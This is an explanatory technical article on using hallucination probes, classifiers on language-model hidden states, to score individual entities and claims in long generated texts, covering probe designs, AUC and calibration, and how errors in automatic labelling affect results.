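# Using hallucination probes trained on short answers to check claims in long texts

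## What is a hallucination probe, and what changes when the answer is a long text?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the text the model is producing is false. A hallucination here is a false or fabricated statement that a model presents as fact. The word has no agreed meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 different frameworks for it and applies the word to any error a model makes. Probes are attractive mainly because the model already computes the activations as it writes, so in the simplest designs a check adds almost no computation and needs no search engine.

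Researchers have trained most of these probes on questions with one short answer. People more often want to check a text like a medical explanation or a biography, where true and false claims appear together.

### From hidden states to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models that have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so each token yields about 131,000 numbers. In a model that writes from left to right, a hidden state depends on its own token and all earlier tokens, but not on later ones.

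A linear probe takes the hidden state h from one chosen layer and turns it into a score p between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. With 4,096 numbers in h, the whole probe consists of 4,097 numbers. (Not every probe is linear. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with roughly 1.1 million.)

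Fitting the probe means finding good values for w and b from labelled examples, while the language model stays unchanged. Each example pairs a hidden state h with a label y, which is 1 if the content was hallucinated and 0 if it was correct. The training procedure computes p for each example and assigns a penalty of −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. A score of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.13 on a hallucinated example and 2.13 on a correct one. To reduce the penalty, the procedure shifts w in proportion to (y − p)h, so badly misjudged examples change the weights most.

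Whoever trains a probe also has to choose which of the model's layers to attach it to. Orgad and colleagues tried them all and found that middle to later layers usually worked best. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) attached its probe about 95% of the way through the layers. Some papers train the probe to predict truth instead of falsehood, and subtracting its score from 1 gives the score used here.

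### One question, one label

Orgad and colleagues illustrate the short-form setting with the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model writes a sentence containing its answer, and a simple program compares that answer with the correct one in the dataset, Hartford. The label is 0 if the model wrote Hartford and 1 if it wrote a wrong answer such as New Haven. The researcher saves one hidden state with that label and repeats the process for a few thousand questions. The resulting table, with one hidden state and one label per row, is all that is needed to fit the probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) still uses this set-up, defining its task as predicting one yes-or-no label for one question and one generated answer.

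We must also choose which token's hidden state to save. *PEP* considers two positions, one before the model begins its answer and one at the second-last token, once the answer is complete. The early hidden state predates the answer, so the score is the same whether the model goes on to write Hartford or New Haven, and can only reflect how likely the model is to get this question right. Orgad and colleagues added a third option, the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that, if changed, would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. In the example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". Finding them is easy to automate because the question fixes what to look for. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o picks them out with 96.6% accuracy.

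Orgad and colleagues call their responses "long-form" because they let the model write freely instead of cutting it off after a word or two. But each response still answers one question with one known answer, so for probing, the setting is short-form.

### A biography with eight things to check

Now suppose that the prompt asks for a short life of Marie Curie, and that the model writes this:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, studied physics in Paris. In 1898 she and her husband Pierre announced the discovery of polonium and thorium. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921.

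A checker might pick out eight items: Warsaw, 1867, Paris, 1898, polonium, thorium, 1903 and 1921. Six are right, but thorium should be radium, and the chemistry prize came in 1911, not 1921.

A single label is no use for this text. Labeling the whole response false would mark six correct items as false along with the two wrong ones, and the reader still wouldn't know which items to look up. The probe needs a label for each of the eight items and has to produce a score for each. Those eight labels are probably less useful for training than eight labels from unrelated trivia questions, because items from one response share a subject and a style.

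A prompt such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" also doesn't mark any token as the answer, so something has to find the items to score first, and recent papers do this in different ways. Obeso and colleagues had a large model with web search mark names, dates, citations and similar items in the training texts, and they score each item by the highest token score inside it. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, had a second model rewrite the text as atomic claims, which are short, self-contained statements of one fact each, and took hidden states from those claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains one probe to judge whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to judge whether the entity is hallucinated.

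A subtler difference is the text that comes before each claim. By the time the model reaches "1921", the hidden state depends on everything it has already written, including the mistake about thorium. In the Connecticut example, little more than the question comes before the answer. A short-answer training set contains no examples of a date that follows a paragraph of the model's own assertions, some of them false, so the probe cannot learn from it how such a paragraph affects the hidden state. Han and colleagues list a related weakness of their own method, which scores each claim independently even though the truth of one claim in a long text can bear on the truth of another.

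Claims can also overlap in the same phrase. The one about the chemistry prize contains a true claim, that Curie won it, and a false one, that she won it in 1921. If the biography added that she died thirteen years later, the implied year of death, 1934, would be right but the interval would be wrong. Han and colleagues reproduce a generated biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin in which one phrase credits him with projects to preserve and promote Ainu culture. Their labels mark the preserving as true and the promoting as false. It is hard to say which tokens in such a phrase a probe should flag.

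The last difference is the base rate, the share of items that are hallucinated. Short-form researchers often fix it at one half. Obeso and colleagues, for example, sampled five answers to each question, kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, and then balanced the two groups. The claims in a biography are not balanced this way. Across four open-weight models that Han and colleagues asked for biographies, the share of false claims ranged from about 29% for a 70-billion-parameter model to about 67% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Fitting b makes a plain linear probe's average score on its training set equal to the share of hallucinated examples there. A probe fitted to a balanced set therefore has a base rate of one half built into its scores, and nothing corrects this when only a quarter of the claims in a text are false.

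### Ranking and calibration

Papers on probes mostly report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Orgad and colleagues found that AUC varied with the token at which the probe was applied. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A probe at the last generated token reached an AUC of 0.71, one at the end of the question 0.76, and one at the last token of the exact answer 0.85.

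AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. Recall at 10% false positives uses a single threshold, set so that the probe wrongly flags 10% of the correct items, and measures the share of hallucinated items that the probe catches. The two measures can give rather different impressions. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues report that their linear probe had an AUC of 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on LongFact, a set of prompts that elicit long, fact-rich responses. Recall fell more sharply, from 86% to 65%.

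Length is probably not the whole reason for the drop, because the TriviaQA test kept only questions the model answered consistently, which removes borderline cases. Even so, something about long text hurts other detectors more than it hurts probes. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty, beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.92. On LongFact, entropy fell to 0.74 and the probe to 0.85. These probes were trained on a mixture of long and short responses, so the figures do not show how well probes would do after training on short responses alone.

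Neither measure reveals whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of error. That property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should turn out right. For a hallucination probe, about 80 of every 100 items scored 0.8 should turn out hallucinated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts items into bins of similar scores and takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of hallucinations. It then averages those gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the items it holds:

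ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − s_m|

Bin m holds n_m of the n items, f_m is the share of items in the bin that are hallucinated, and s_m is their average score. A perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE of 0. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, so small differences between papers may mean little. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

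In a made-up example, a probe gives five items a score of 0.8 and five others a score of 0.2. Squaring the scores turns them into 0.64 and 0.04, which changes their calibration but keeps the items in the same order.

| Items | Hallucinated | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Five items score 0.8, and four of them are hallucinated. Another five score 0.2, and one of them is hallucinated. These scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the share of hallucinated items in each group, so ECE is 0. Of the 25 ways to pair a hallucinated item with a correct one, the hallucinated item scores higher in 16, the two tie in 8, and the correct item scores higher in 1. Ties count as half, so AUC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Squaring the scores changes them to 0.64 and 0.04 but keeps the items in the same order, so AUC stays at 0.80. Both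 groups' scores are now off by 0.16, which raises ECE to 0.16. A user who flags everything above 0.7 would get five flags from the original scores and none from the squared ones.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a high AUC either. A probe that gave all ten items a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0, because half of them are hallucinated, but its AUC would be 0.5, so it would be useless for finding errors. Kadavath and colleagues call AUC "indifferent to calibration". A high AUC, on short answers or long ones, is evidence that a probe ranks items well, but it doesn't show whether its scores can be read as probabilities.

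### Why the training data are short

Short answers are easier to label than long texts. Datasets such as TriviaQA include the correct answers, so a string comparison or a quick query to another model can label each response, whereas someone labelling a long text has to find every claim and look it up. Training probes on short answers avoids that work, but Obeso and colleagues found that these probes perform worse on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

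Early research mostly used short questions and statements that were easy to mark as right or wrong. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models with an extra output that predicts, from a question alone, whether the model can answer it. After training on TriviaQA, this output worked in part on arithmetic, code and story completion, but was poorly calibrated there. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) fitted a linear probe to yes-or-no questions without labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The probe averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 84% for a probe trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 single sentences about subjects such as cities and chemical elements, and their classifier told true from false on unseen subjects with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%,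 depending on the model. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues used ten datasets, all with clear right answers, and left open-ended tasks to future research. One exception was a 2024 paper by CH-Wang and colleagues on probes that mark unsupported spans in summaries, but those probes compared a text with its source document, not with facts about the world. Han and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues turned to long factual texts in 2025. At the end of that year, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* still described most research as working on whole statements, with little attention to the individual names, dates and citations inside them.

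## How is a score attached to one entity or claim inside a long text?

A probe turns one hidden state into one score, but a checker needs a score for a date like "1921" or a claim like "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921", each of which spans several tokens. Token scoring gives every token a score and takes the highest one inside each entity. Claim re-encoding rewrites the text as separate sentences and scores each one alone. A claim-masked head marks the tokens that make a claim in the original text and scores them together.

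### Token scoring

Obeso and colleagues run a linear probe on every token as the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probe sits at layer 30. It gives each token i a score p_i, and the score of an entity s is the highest score of any token in it:

score(s) = max p_i, for all tokens i in s

They illustrate why the maximum makes sense with the phrase "born in 2002". If the model splits it into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02", and the person was really born in 2005, only "02" makes the phrase false. If the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.33, which looks low enough to ignore, while their maximum is 0.9.

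The same phrase causes trouble in training. The annotator labels the whole span as hallucinated, and copying that label to each token would train the probe to give "born" a high score. But the hidden state at "born" doesn't depend on the year that follows, and in other biographies the same word comes before a correct year. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties in their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

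L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty already described for fitting a linear probe. The first sum runs over every token in the text. Tokens inside an entity take the entity's label, and all other tokens take the label 0. The weight w_i is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because the other tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens and would otherwise dominate the sum. The second sum runs over entities and counts only the highest-scoring token in each.

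With the scores above, the first sum gives "born in 2002" a penalty of 10 × (2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11), or about 63, nearly all of it from tokens that contain no error. The second sum gives a penalty of 0.11, because one token already scores high. If the phrase were correct, the second penalty would be 2.30, and it would fall only if all four tokens scored low.

The second sum adjusts the probe through only the highest-scoring token in each entity, which is a weakness early in training because that token is more or less arbitrary before the probe has learned anything. Obeso and colleagues therefore raise ω gradually from 0 to 1. At first every token contributes, which keeps training stable, and later training focuses on each entity's top token. The formula implies that tokens outside the annotated entities drop out of the loss once ω reaches 1, so training no longer keeps their scores low.

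*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* uses a softer version of the span term, which weights the tokens in a span instead of picking a single token. Removing this term lowered AUC by only 0.013 but lowered recall at 10% false positives by 0.17, so it seems to matter mostly at the strict thresholds that people would use. This evidence is rather weak, because the paper's AUC and accuracy values agree to four decimal places for every probe, which suggests a mistake. The same paper searched for the best layer and chose layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B, well below layer 30 (about 95% depth), so the 95% depth is best treated as a default.

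Taking the maximum also makes long spans more likely to be flagged, because the score isn't corrected for length. In Llama-3.1-8B's responses to LongFact++, a larger and more varied companion to LongFact, the median entity span is 5 tokens long and the 90th percentile is 13. If each token in a correct span had an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a 5-token span would trigger a false alarm 23% of the time and a 13-token span 49% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, and the span term penalises high scores in correct spans, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

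Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger variant with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers below the probe. The adapters change the model that writes the text. Without a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2%. A plain linear probe avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

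### Finding the entities to score

The span-max rule requires the start and end of each entity. In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, the annotating model supplies these spans, so AUC measures how well the probe separates hallucinated entities from correct ones once the spans are known. A user reading a response as it is generated has a score for every token but no spans. If the probe gives a high score to an ordinary word outside any entity, the user sees a false alarm that the evaluation doesn't count.

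*Features as Rewards* describes a system for Google's Gemma-3-12B that finds entities with a small four-layer transformer, then scores each one with a probe that takes a learned weighted average over the entity's tokens. With spans supplied by the annotator, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94. When the system had to find its own spans and flagged everything that scored 0.7 or more, 85% to 88% of its flags were right, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the hallucinated entities. These results can't be compared directly, because AUC and recall measure different things and the second test used hidden states from a version of the model that had been trained further after the probes were fitted. Still, a system that ranks supplied entities very well can evidently miss about four in ten hallucinations when it has to find the entities itself.

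Marking the exact token where a hallucination begins is even harder. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to tag each token as the beginning of a hallucination, the continuation of one, or neither. For SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 265 of 10,985 test tokens were beginnings. The most precise classifier was right 54% of the time when it marked a beginning, and it found 23% of all beginnings. Its AUC for the same task was 0.895, which shows that AUC can be high even when a classifier misses most examples of a rare class.

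The more elaborate classifiers, which model the sequence of tags, had higher precision but lower recall than a simple network that classifies each token separately. On F1, which combines the two measures, the simple network scored 0.35 for SmolLM2 and the most elaborate classifier scored 0.33. The hidden state probably already contains most of the useful information from earlier tokens.

### Claim re-encoding

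Han and colleagues score whole claims, and they do it after the model has finished writing. Take the last sentence of the Curie biography: "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." Their procedure would go like this:

1. An extractor, GPT-4o-mini in their experiments, splits the sentence into atomic claims and fills in missing context. One of them might read "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." The extractor also records which stretch of the original text makes the claim.
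2. A language model processes that claim alone, without the biography around it. This can be the model that wrote the biography or a smaller one.
3. The probe takes the hidden state of the claim's last token, usually the full stop, and estimates the probability that the claim is true.
4. The score goes back to the recorded stretch of text, so that a user can see it there. If two claims share a token, the token goes to the first.

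One claim extracted from a biography of Alexander Vovin was that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gave this false claim a 48% chance of being true, which is a hallucination score of 0.52.

The choice of token strongly affects how well a probe works. For Llama-3.1-8B, on held-out claims from the training dataset, a probe on the first token of each claim had an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. The AUC was 0.77 on the second-last token and 0.80 on the last. This is expected, because the first token is often only part of a name, while the model's representation at the last token depends on the entire claim.

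Re-encoding has an advantage over token scoring when a sentence puts the detail before the event, because it waits until the claim is complete. For example, the model writes the year before it names the discovery in "In 1898 she and her husband Pierre announced the discovery of polonium". If the year were wrong, the hidden state at "1898" could show the error only to the extent that the model had already settled on what came next.

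In their main test, Han and colleagues trained probes on claims from LongFact responses and tested them on claims from biographies of 30 people. The probes' AUC was 0.726 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.736 for 8 billion, 0.745 for 70 billion and 0.758 for 405 billion. The probes did better than semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. They roughly matched the best sampling methods while using about a hundredth of the computation.

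Han and colleagues describe a steady improvement with model size, which could mean that larger models have clearer internal signals of truth. But the trend may be partly due to training data, since the probe for the largest model had 4,469 training claims and the probe for the smallest had 1,531. The test sets also differ because each model judged its own claims, which makes the models harder to compare.

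The subject of the training claims also affected accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on LongFact claims had an AUC of 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims and 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies, a narrower set, had an AUC of 0.86 on held-out biographies but only 0.71 on LongFact. This gap is a reason to be careful with any probe tested only on the kind of data it was trained on.

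More surprisingly, the model reading the claim doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.767 on claims written by the 405-billion-parameter model, about the same as the larger model achieved on its own claims. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not public, probes on the four Llama models reached between 0.62 and 0.71. Re-encoding can therefore be used on claims from closed models. The results also suggest that the probe mostly detects whether a sentence fits what the reading model has learned, not how uncertain the writing model was. Re-encoding the claim on its own discards any trace of that uncertainty in the original hidden states.

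### Claim-masked heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, also begin by extracting claims, but they use the extractor only to locate each claim's tokens in the original text. Their "head" is a small transformer of about 10 million parameters attached to a frozen language model. It reads two by-products of text generation rather than hidden states, so it isn't a hallucination probe in the strict sense used here.

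Shelmanov and colleagues use two kinds of data from the language model: its attention weights and the probabilities it assigns to its top candidates for the next token. As the model processes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. Shelmanov and colleagues collect only the weights from each token to the few tokens just before it, and found that two to five preceding tokens were enough.

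The head compresses these numbers into one vector per token, then adds a learned marker showing whether the token belongs to the claim being scored. The small transformer processes the whole marked sequence, so the surrounding text can affect the score. The head then averages its output over the claim's tokens and turns the average into a score. To score another claim in the same text, the head moves the markers and runs again.

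Averaging over "born in 2002" can still capture a problem at "02", because the head averages after its transformer has passed information between tokens. By then, the vector for "born" can reflect the problem too.

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head on 57,671 claims from biographies written by Mistral 7B, many times more than Han and colleagues used. They then tested it on new biographies and seven other subjects, measuring performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, recall is the share of false claims that get flagged, and the curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Chance level for PR-AUC equals the share of false claims in the test set, rather than a fixed 0.5. The scores in the table therefore have to be read against its random baseline, and they can't be compared with the AUC values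 of Han and colleagues.

| Subject | Random baseline | Hidden-state probe | Claim-masked head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

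The head's PR-AUCs of 0.56 on artworks and 0.47 on movies are not directly comparable, because chance PR-AUC equals the share of claims that are false, which was more than a quarter for artworks and a tenth for movies. The head covers 52% of the distance between chance and a perfect score of 1 for biographies, about 41% for both movies and artworks, and 25% for landmarks. It still works outside its training subject, but it loses a good part of its advantage over chance. Adding training texts from the other subjects, always leaving out the one under test, raised PR-AUC by at most 0.02.

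The hidden-state probe in the table is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier that scores each token and averages the scores over the claim. It is the method here most like an ordinary hallucination probe. It beats chance on every subject and beats the head on landmarks. It may be a somewhat weak baseline, because averaging raw token scores dilutes the signal from an error in a single token.

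Shelmanov and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by feeding different inputs to the same kind of head. On held-out biographies, hidden states alone gave a PR-AUC of 0.58, attention and token probabilities together gave 0.64, and all three gave only 0.59. Heads that used hidden states started to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, meaning they kept improving on the training claims but not on new ones. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of information about subject matter in hidden states, which a classifier can learn to use instead of learning about truth. If that's right, a hidden-state probe may transfer poorly from trivia to long texts. But this comparison used only biographies, so it doesn't test such a transfer.

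### What each design keeps and loses

| | Token scoring | Claim re-encoding | Claim-masked head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item scored | Entity | Claim | Claim |
| Input | Hidden states from the original text | Hidden state of the rewritten claim | Attention and token probabilities from the original text |
| Score available | As each token appears | After claim extraction | After claim extraction |
| Original context | Everything before the token | Only what the extractor writes into the claim | Kept |
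| Extractor needed in use | No | Yes | Yes |

Token scoring is the only one of these designs that can flag a wrong date as soon as the model writes it. The others have to wait at least until the claim is complete, and in the published experiments they waited for the whole response. They also need more computation than they first appear to. Shelmanov and colleagues report that their head adds about 5% to the time needed to generate and score a text, but that figure excludes claim extraction, which they did with GPT-4o. They argue that a small specialised model could extract claims with negligible overhead, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

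An extractor can also make mistakes that no probe can correct. If it misses a claim, that claim gets no score. Re-encoding is more vulnerable to extractor mistakes than a claim-masked head because the extractor also chooses the claim's wording. If the Curie biography added that she died thirteen years later, the extractor could write either the correct year of death or the wrong interval, and the probe would score a different statement in each case. With a claim-masked head, the extractor can still select the wrong tokens, but the numbers for those tokens come from the text as the model wrote it.

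Token scoring gives the most precise location, although an annotator still has to decide what counts as an entity in the training data. Gupta and Buscaldi left the probes of Han and colleagues out of their experiments, arguing that a single score per claim can't be mapped onto individual tokens. That is slightly too strong, since Han and colleagues do colour the original text with their scores, but every token in a coloured stretch gets the same score. A reader can see that something in "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" may be wrong, but not that the error is in the year.

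None of these papers tests all three designs on the same texts with the same labels, so we can't tell which detects the most hallucinations. Token scoring is the obvious choice for live warnings. When checking a finished report, the delay from running an extractor matters little, and a score for the whole claim is probably closer to what the reader wants to know.

Re-encoding also appeals to anyone who wants to train on short answers because it turns a long text into short statements, each with a clear end. Han and colleagues think this uniform format is one reason simple linear probes work so well on them. A trivia question and its answer can be rewritten in the same form, so that "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and "New Haven" become "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven." This would remove the differences in length and position between the two kinds of data, but not the differences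 in which facts the statements are about, how many of them are false, or what sort of mistakes they contain. Han and colleagues trained their probes on claims extracted from long texts, so their results don't show that a probe trained on trivia answers would work on such claims.

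## How are labels for long texts made, and how often are they wrong?

A probe learns whatever separates the items labelled as hallucinated from those labelled as correct, including the labeller's mistakes. These mistakes are fairly rare for short answers but common enough for long texts to change what a probe's scores mean. They also distort the tests, because researchers usually label training and test texts in the same way.

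### Short answers

Obeso and colleagues build their balanced TriviaQA set using only questions that the model answers correctly in all five attempts or in none. A second language model checks each answer against the correct one, and the label is applied only to the entity in the response that answers the question. This gave them 2,000 short responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 from Llama-3.3-70B.

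The filter removes most of the questions that the model answers inconsistently. If the model has probability q of answering correctly on each try, the filter keeps the question with probability q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵. This is 95% for q = 0.99, 33% for q = 0.8 and 6% for q = 0.5. Claims in long texts are not filtered this way, which may affect how well a probe trained on trivia works on them.

The filter also helps keep wrong labels out of the training set. If the judge misgrades one answer out of five, the filter usually removes the question. A wrong label remains only when the judge makes the same mistake every time, as it might if the dataset lacked a valid alternative name for the answer.

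A judge that sees each answer only once makes more mistakes. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compared its judge with human ratings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge agreed with the humans on 95.3% of answers, but it rejected 8.5% of the answers that the humans had accepted. Labeling answers by how many words they share with the correct answer would probably be less accurate. *CHORD* (2026) points out that a correct answer in different words can get a low overlap score, while a fluent wrong answer can get a high one. Answers of "I don't know" also need a label. *CHORD* groups them with the correct answers because admitting uncertainty is different from confidently stating something false.

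### From a prompt to labelled entities

Obeso and colleagues found that the 2,280 prompts in LongFact often drew vague responses, so they built LongFact++. A language model proposed 1,000 narrow topics, such as the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication in herpesviruses, and a model then wrote 20 questions about each. They also added 500 biography prompts, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 prompts about landmark US court cases. They chose famous cases because models often refused to describe obscure ones, and a probe can learn little from a refusal. They ended each prompt with a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible". This request probably leads to texts with more names and dates than ordinary responses, and perhaps more errors.

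Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then annotates each response. For each entity, it returns the exact words, a short reason and a label of "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in its context as well as real, so "thorium" in the Curie biography would be labeled "Not Supported" even though thorium exists. Claude's instructions are to ignore small technicalities and look for things that the model that wrote the response has "clearly bullshitted".

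The annotator can hallucinate too. Obeso and colleagues give the example of an annotation about Accel Partners investing $5 million in Facebook, for a text that never mentions Accel Partners. To prevent this, they keep an entity only if its exact words appear in the response. *LEMON* (2026) uses the same rule when labelling responses against source documents. The rule removes invented entities, but it doesn't catch wrong labels on entities that do appear in the response.

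*Features as Rewards* also labels responses to LongFact++, but it uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the entities first and then grade them with web search in a separate step. Responses from Gemma-3-12B contained about 64 entities on average, so labelling one response takes dozens of checks.

### Obscure facts that happen to be true

Obeso and colleagues treat both Not Supported and Insufficient Information as hallucinated. This makes sense for some kinds of entity, such as journal articles, because an article that a web search can't find probably doesn't exist. But a search may also fail to find the birth year of a minor eighteenth-century official, even if the text gives it correctly. The annotator is also instructed to choose Insufficient Information rather than guess when a claim is highly specific or obscure. A true but obscure detail therefore has a good chance of being labeled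 a hallucination in the training set.

Suppose the language model learned an obscure person's birth year from a digitised book and states it correctly, but the claim is labelled as hallucinated. The model's hidden state may show that it is recalling something familiar, but training still penalises the probe for giving the claim a low score. The probe can reduce the penalty by relying on signs of obscurity in the hidden state, such as a rare name or a narrow topic. It would then give higher scores to obscure facts in general, including ones the model knows.

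The labelling rules suggest that a probe trained this way partly estimates whether an annotator with a search engine could confirm the item, though this effect has not been measured. It may not matter to someone deciding what to look up, because obscure details deserve a check anyway, but it would mislead someone who takes a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the item is false. One could measure the effect by training a second probe without the Insufficient Information items and comparing the two probes on obscure facts that a specialist has confirmed.

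### What the audits found

Obeso and colleagues first had a human check 50 randomly chosen entities by web search, without seeing the annotator's labels. The human agreed with 84% of the labels. With only 50 entities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only entities the annotator had marked, so it couldn't reveal errors the annotator had overlooked.

To measure how many errors the annotator misses, the researchers planted errors in texts. They took passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rephrase them as conversation, and then had a model insert subtle mistakes, such as incorrect dates, misattributed quotes and wrong numbers. They recorded the location of every change, so they knew what the annotator should find. The 100 texts contained 904 planted errors, and the annotator caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities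 it marked in unchanged passages.

In these texts, all 175 errors that the annotator missed were in spans it never marked. It correctly labeled all 729 altered entities that it did mark. Extracting entities in a separate step, as *Features as Rewards* does, might reduce these omissions.

Missed errors do limited damage in training. If the annotator overlooks "1921" in the Curie biography, its tokens are wrongly labeled 0, like ordinary background text. But background tokens have little weight in the loss. Obeso and colleagues point to this low weight as a partial remedy.

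Annotation errors also distort test results, though this is harder to see. A probe is scored only on annotated entities, so its score doesn't fall when it misses an error that the annotator also missed. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of hallucinated entities on LongFact at a 10% false positive rate. If the annotator overlooked a fifth of the real errors there and the probe missed all of those too, the probe would have caught only about 52% of the total. This calculation is pessimistic and ignores wrongly flagged entities, but the published recall doesn't rule out such a result.

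In a third check, Claude Opus 4, a more capable model from the same company as the original annotator, relabelled 224 test responses from Llama-3.1-8B. With the new labels, the AUC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923, and that of the Llama-3.3-70B probe on the same responses rose from 0.933 to 0.941. The results evidently don't depend much on which of the two models does the labelling. This is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because two models from the same company, both using web search, could easily make the same mistakes.

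Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may make the annotator look more accurate than it is. Facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, and errors that a model makes on its own can be subtler than errors it inserts on request. The rate of false flags could be higher on texts about obscure subjects.

Audits of other automatic checkers give widely different results. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) looks at 606 claims that a verifier had refuted by comparing them with a collection of heart-disease guidelines.

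| What the audit found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with them and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source confirmed the claim and the guidelines did not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the refuted claims were hallucinations in the sense relevant to the paper. The 50 claims confirmed elsewhere were right but the evidence for them was missing, as with obscure facts that a web search can't find. The same claim often recurred across runs, and the 606 cases reduce to 160 groups, so a few repeated verifier mistakes could account for much of the 39%.

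*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports much better figures for claims about 30 companies. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, or 94%. They also checked 500 extracted claims and found the boundaries correct in 96%. The paper is still a draft, and the error counts for claims marked as verified are blank, so it doesn't show how many false claims the verifier marked as verified.

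The medical verifier is not necessarily twice as bad as the financial one, because the share of refutations that are right depends on how many claims were false to begin with, as well as on how often the verifier refutes true ones. If nearly all the claims are true, most refutations will be wrong even when the verifier is accurate.

### What wrong labels do to scores and to AUC

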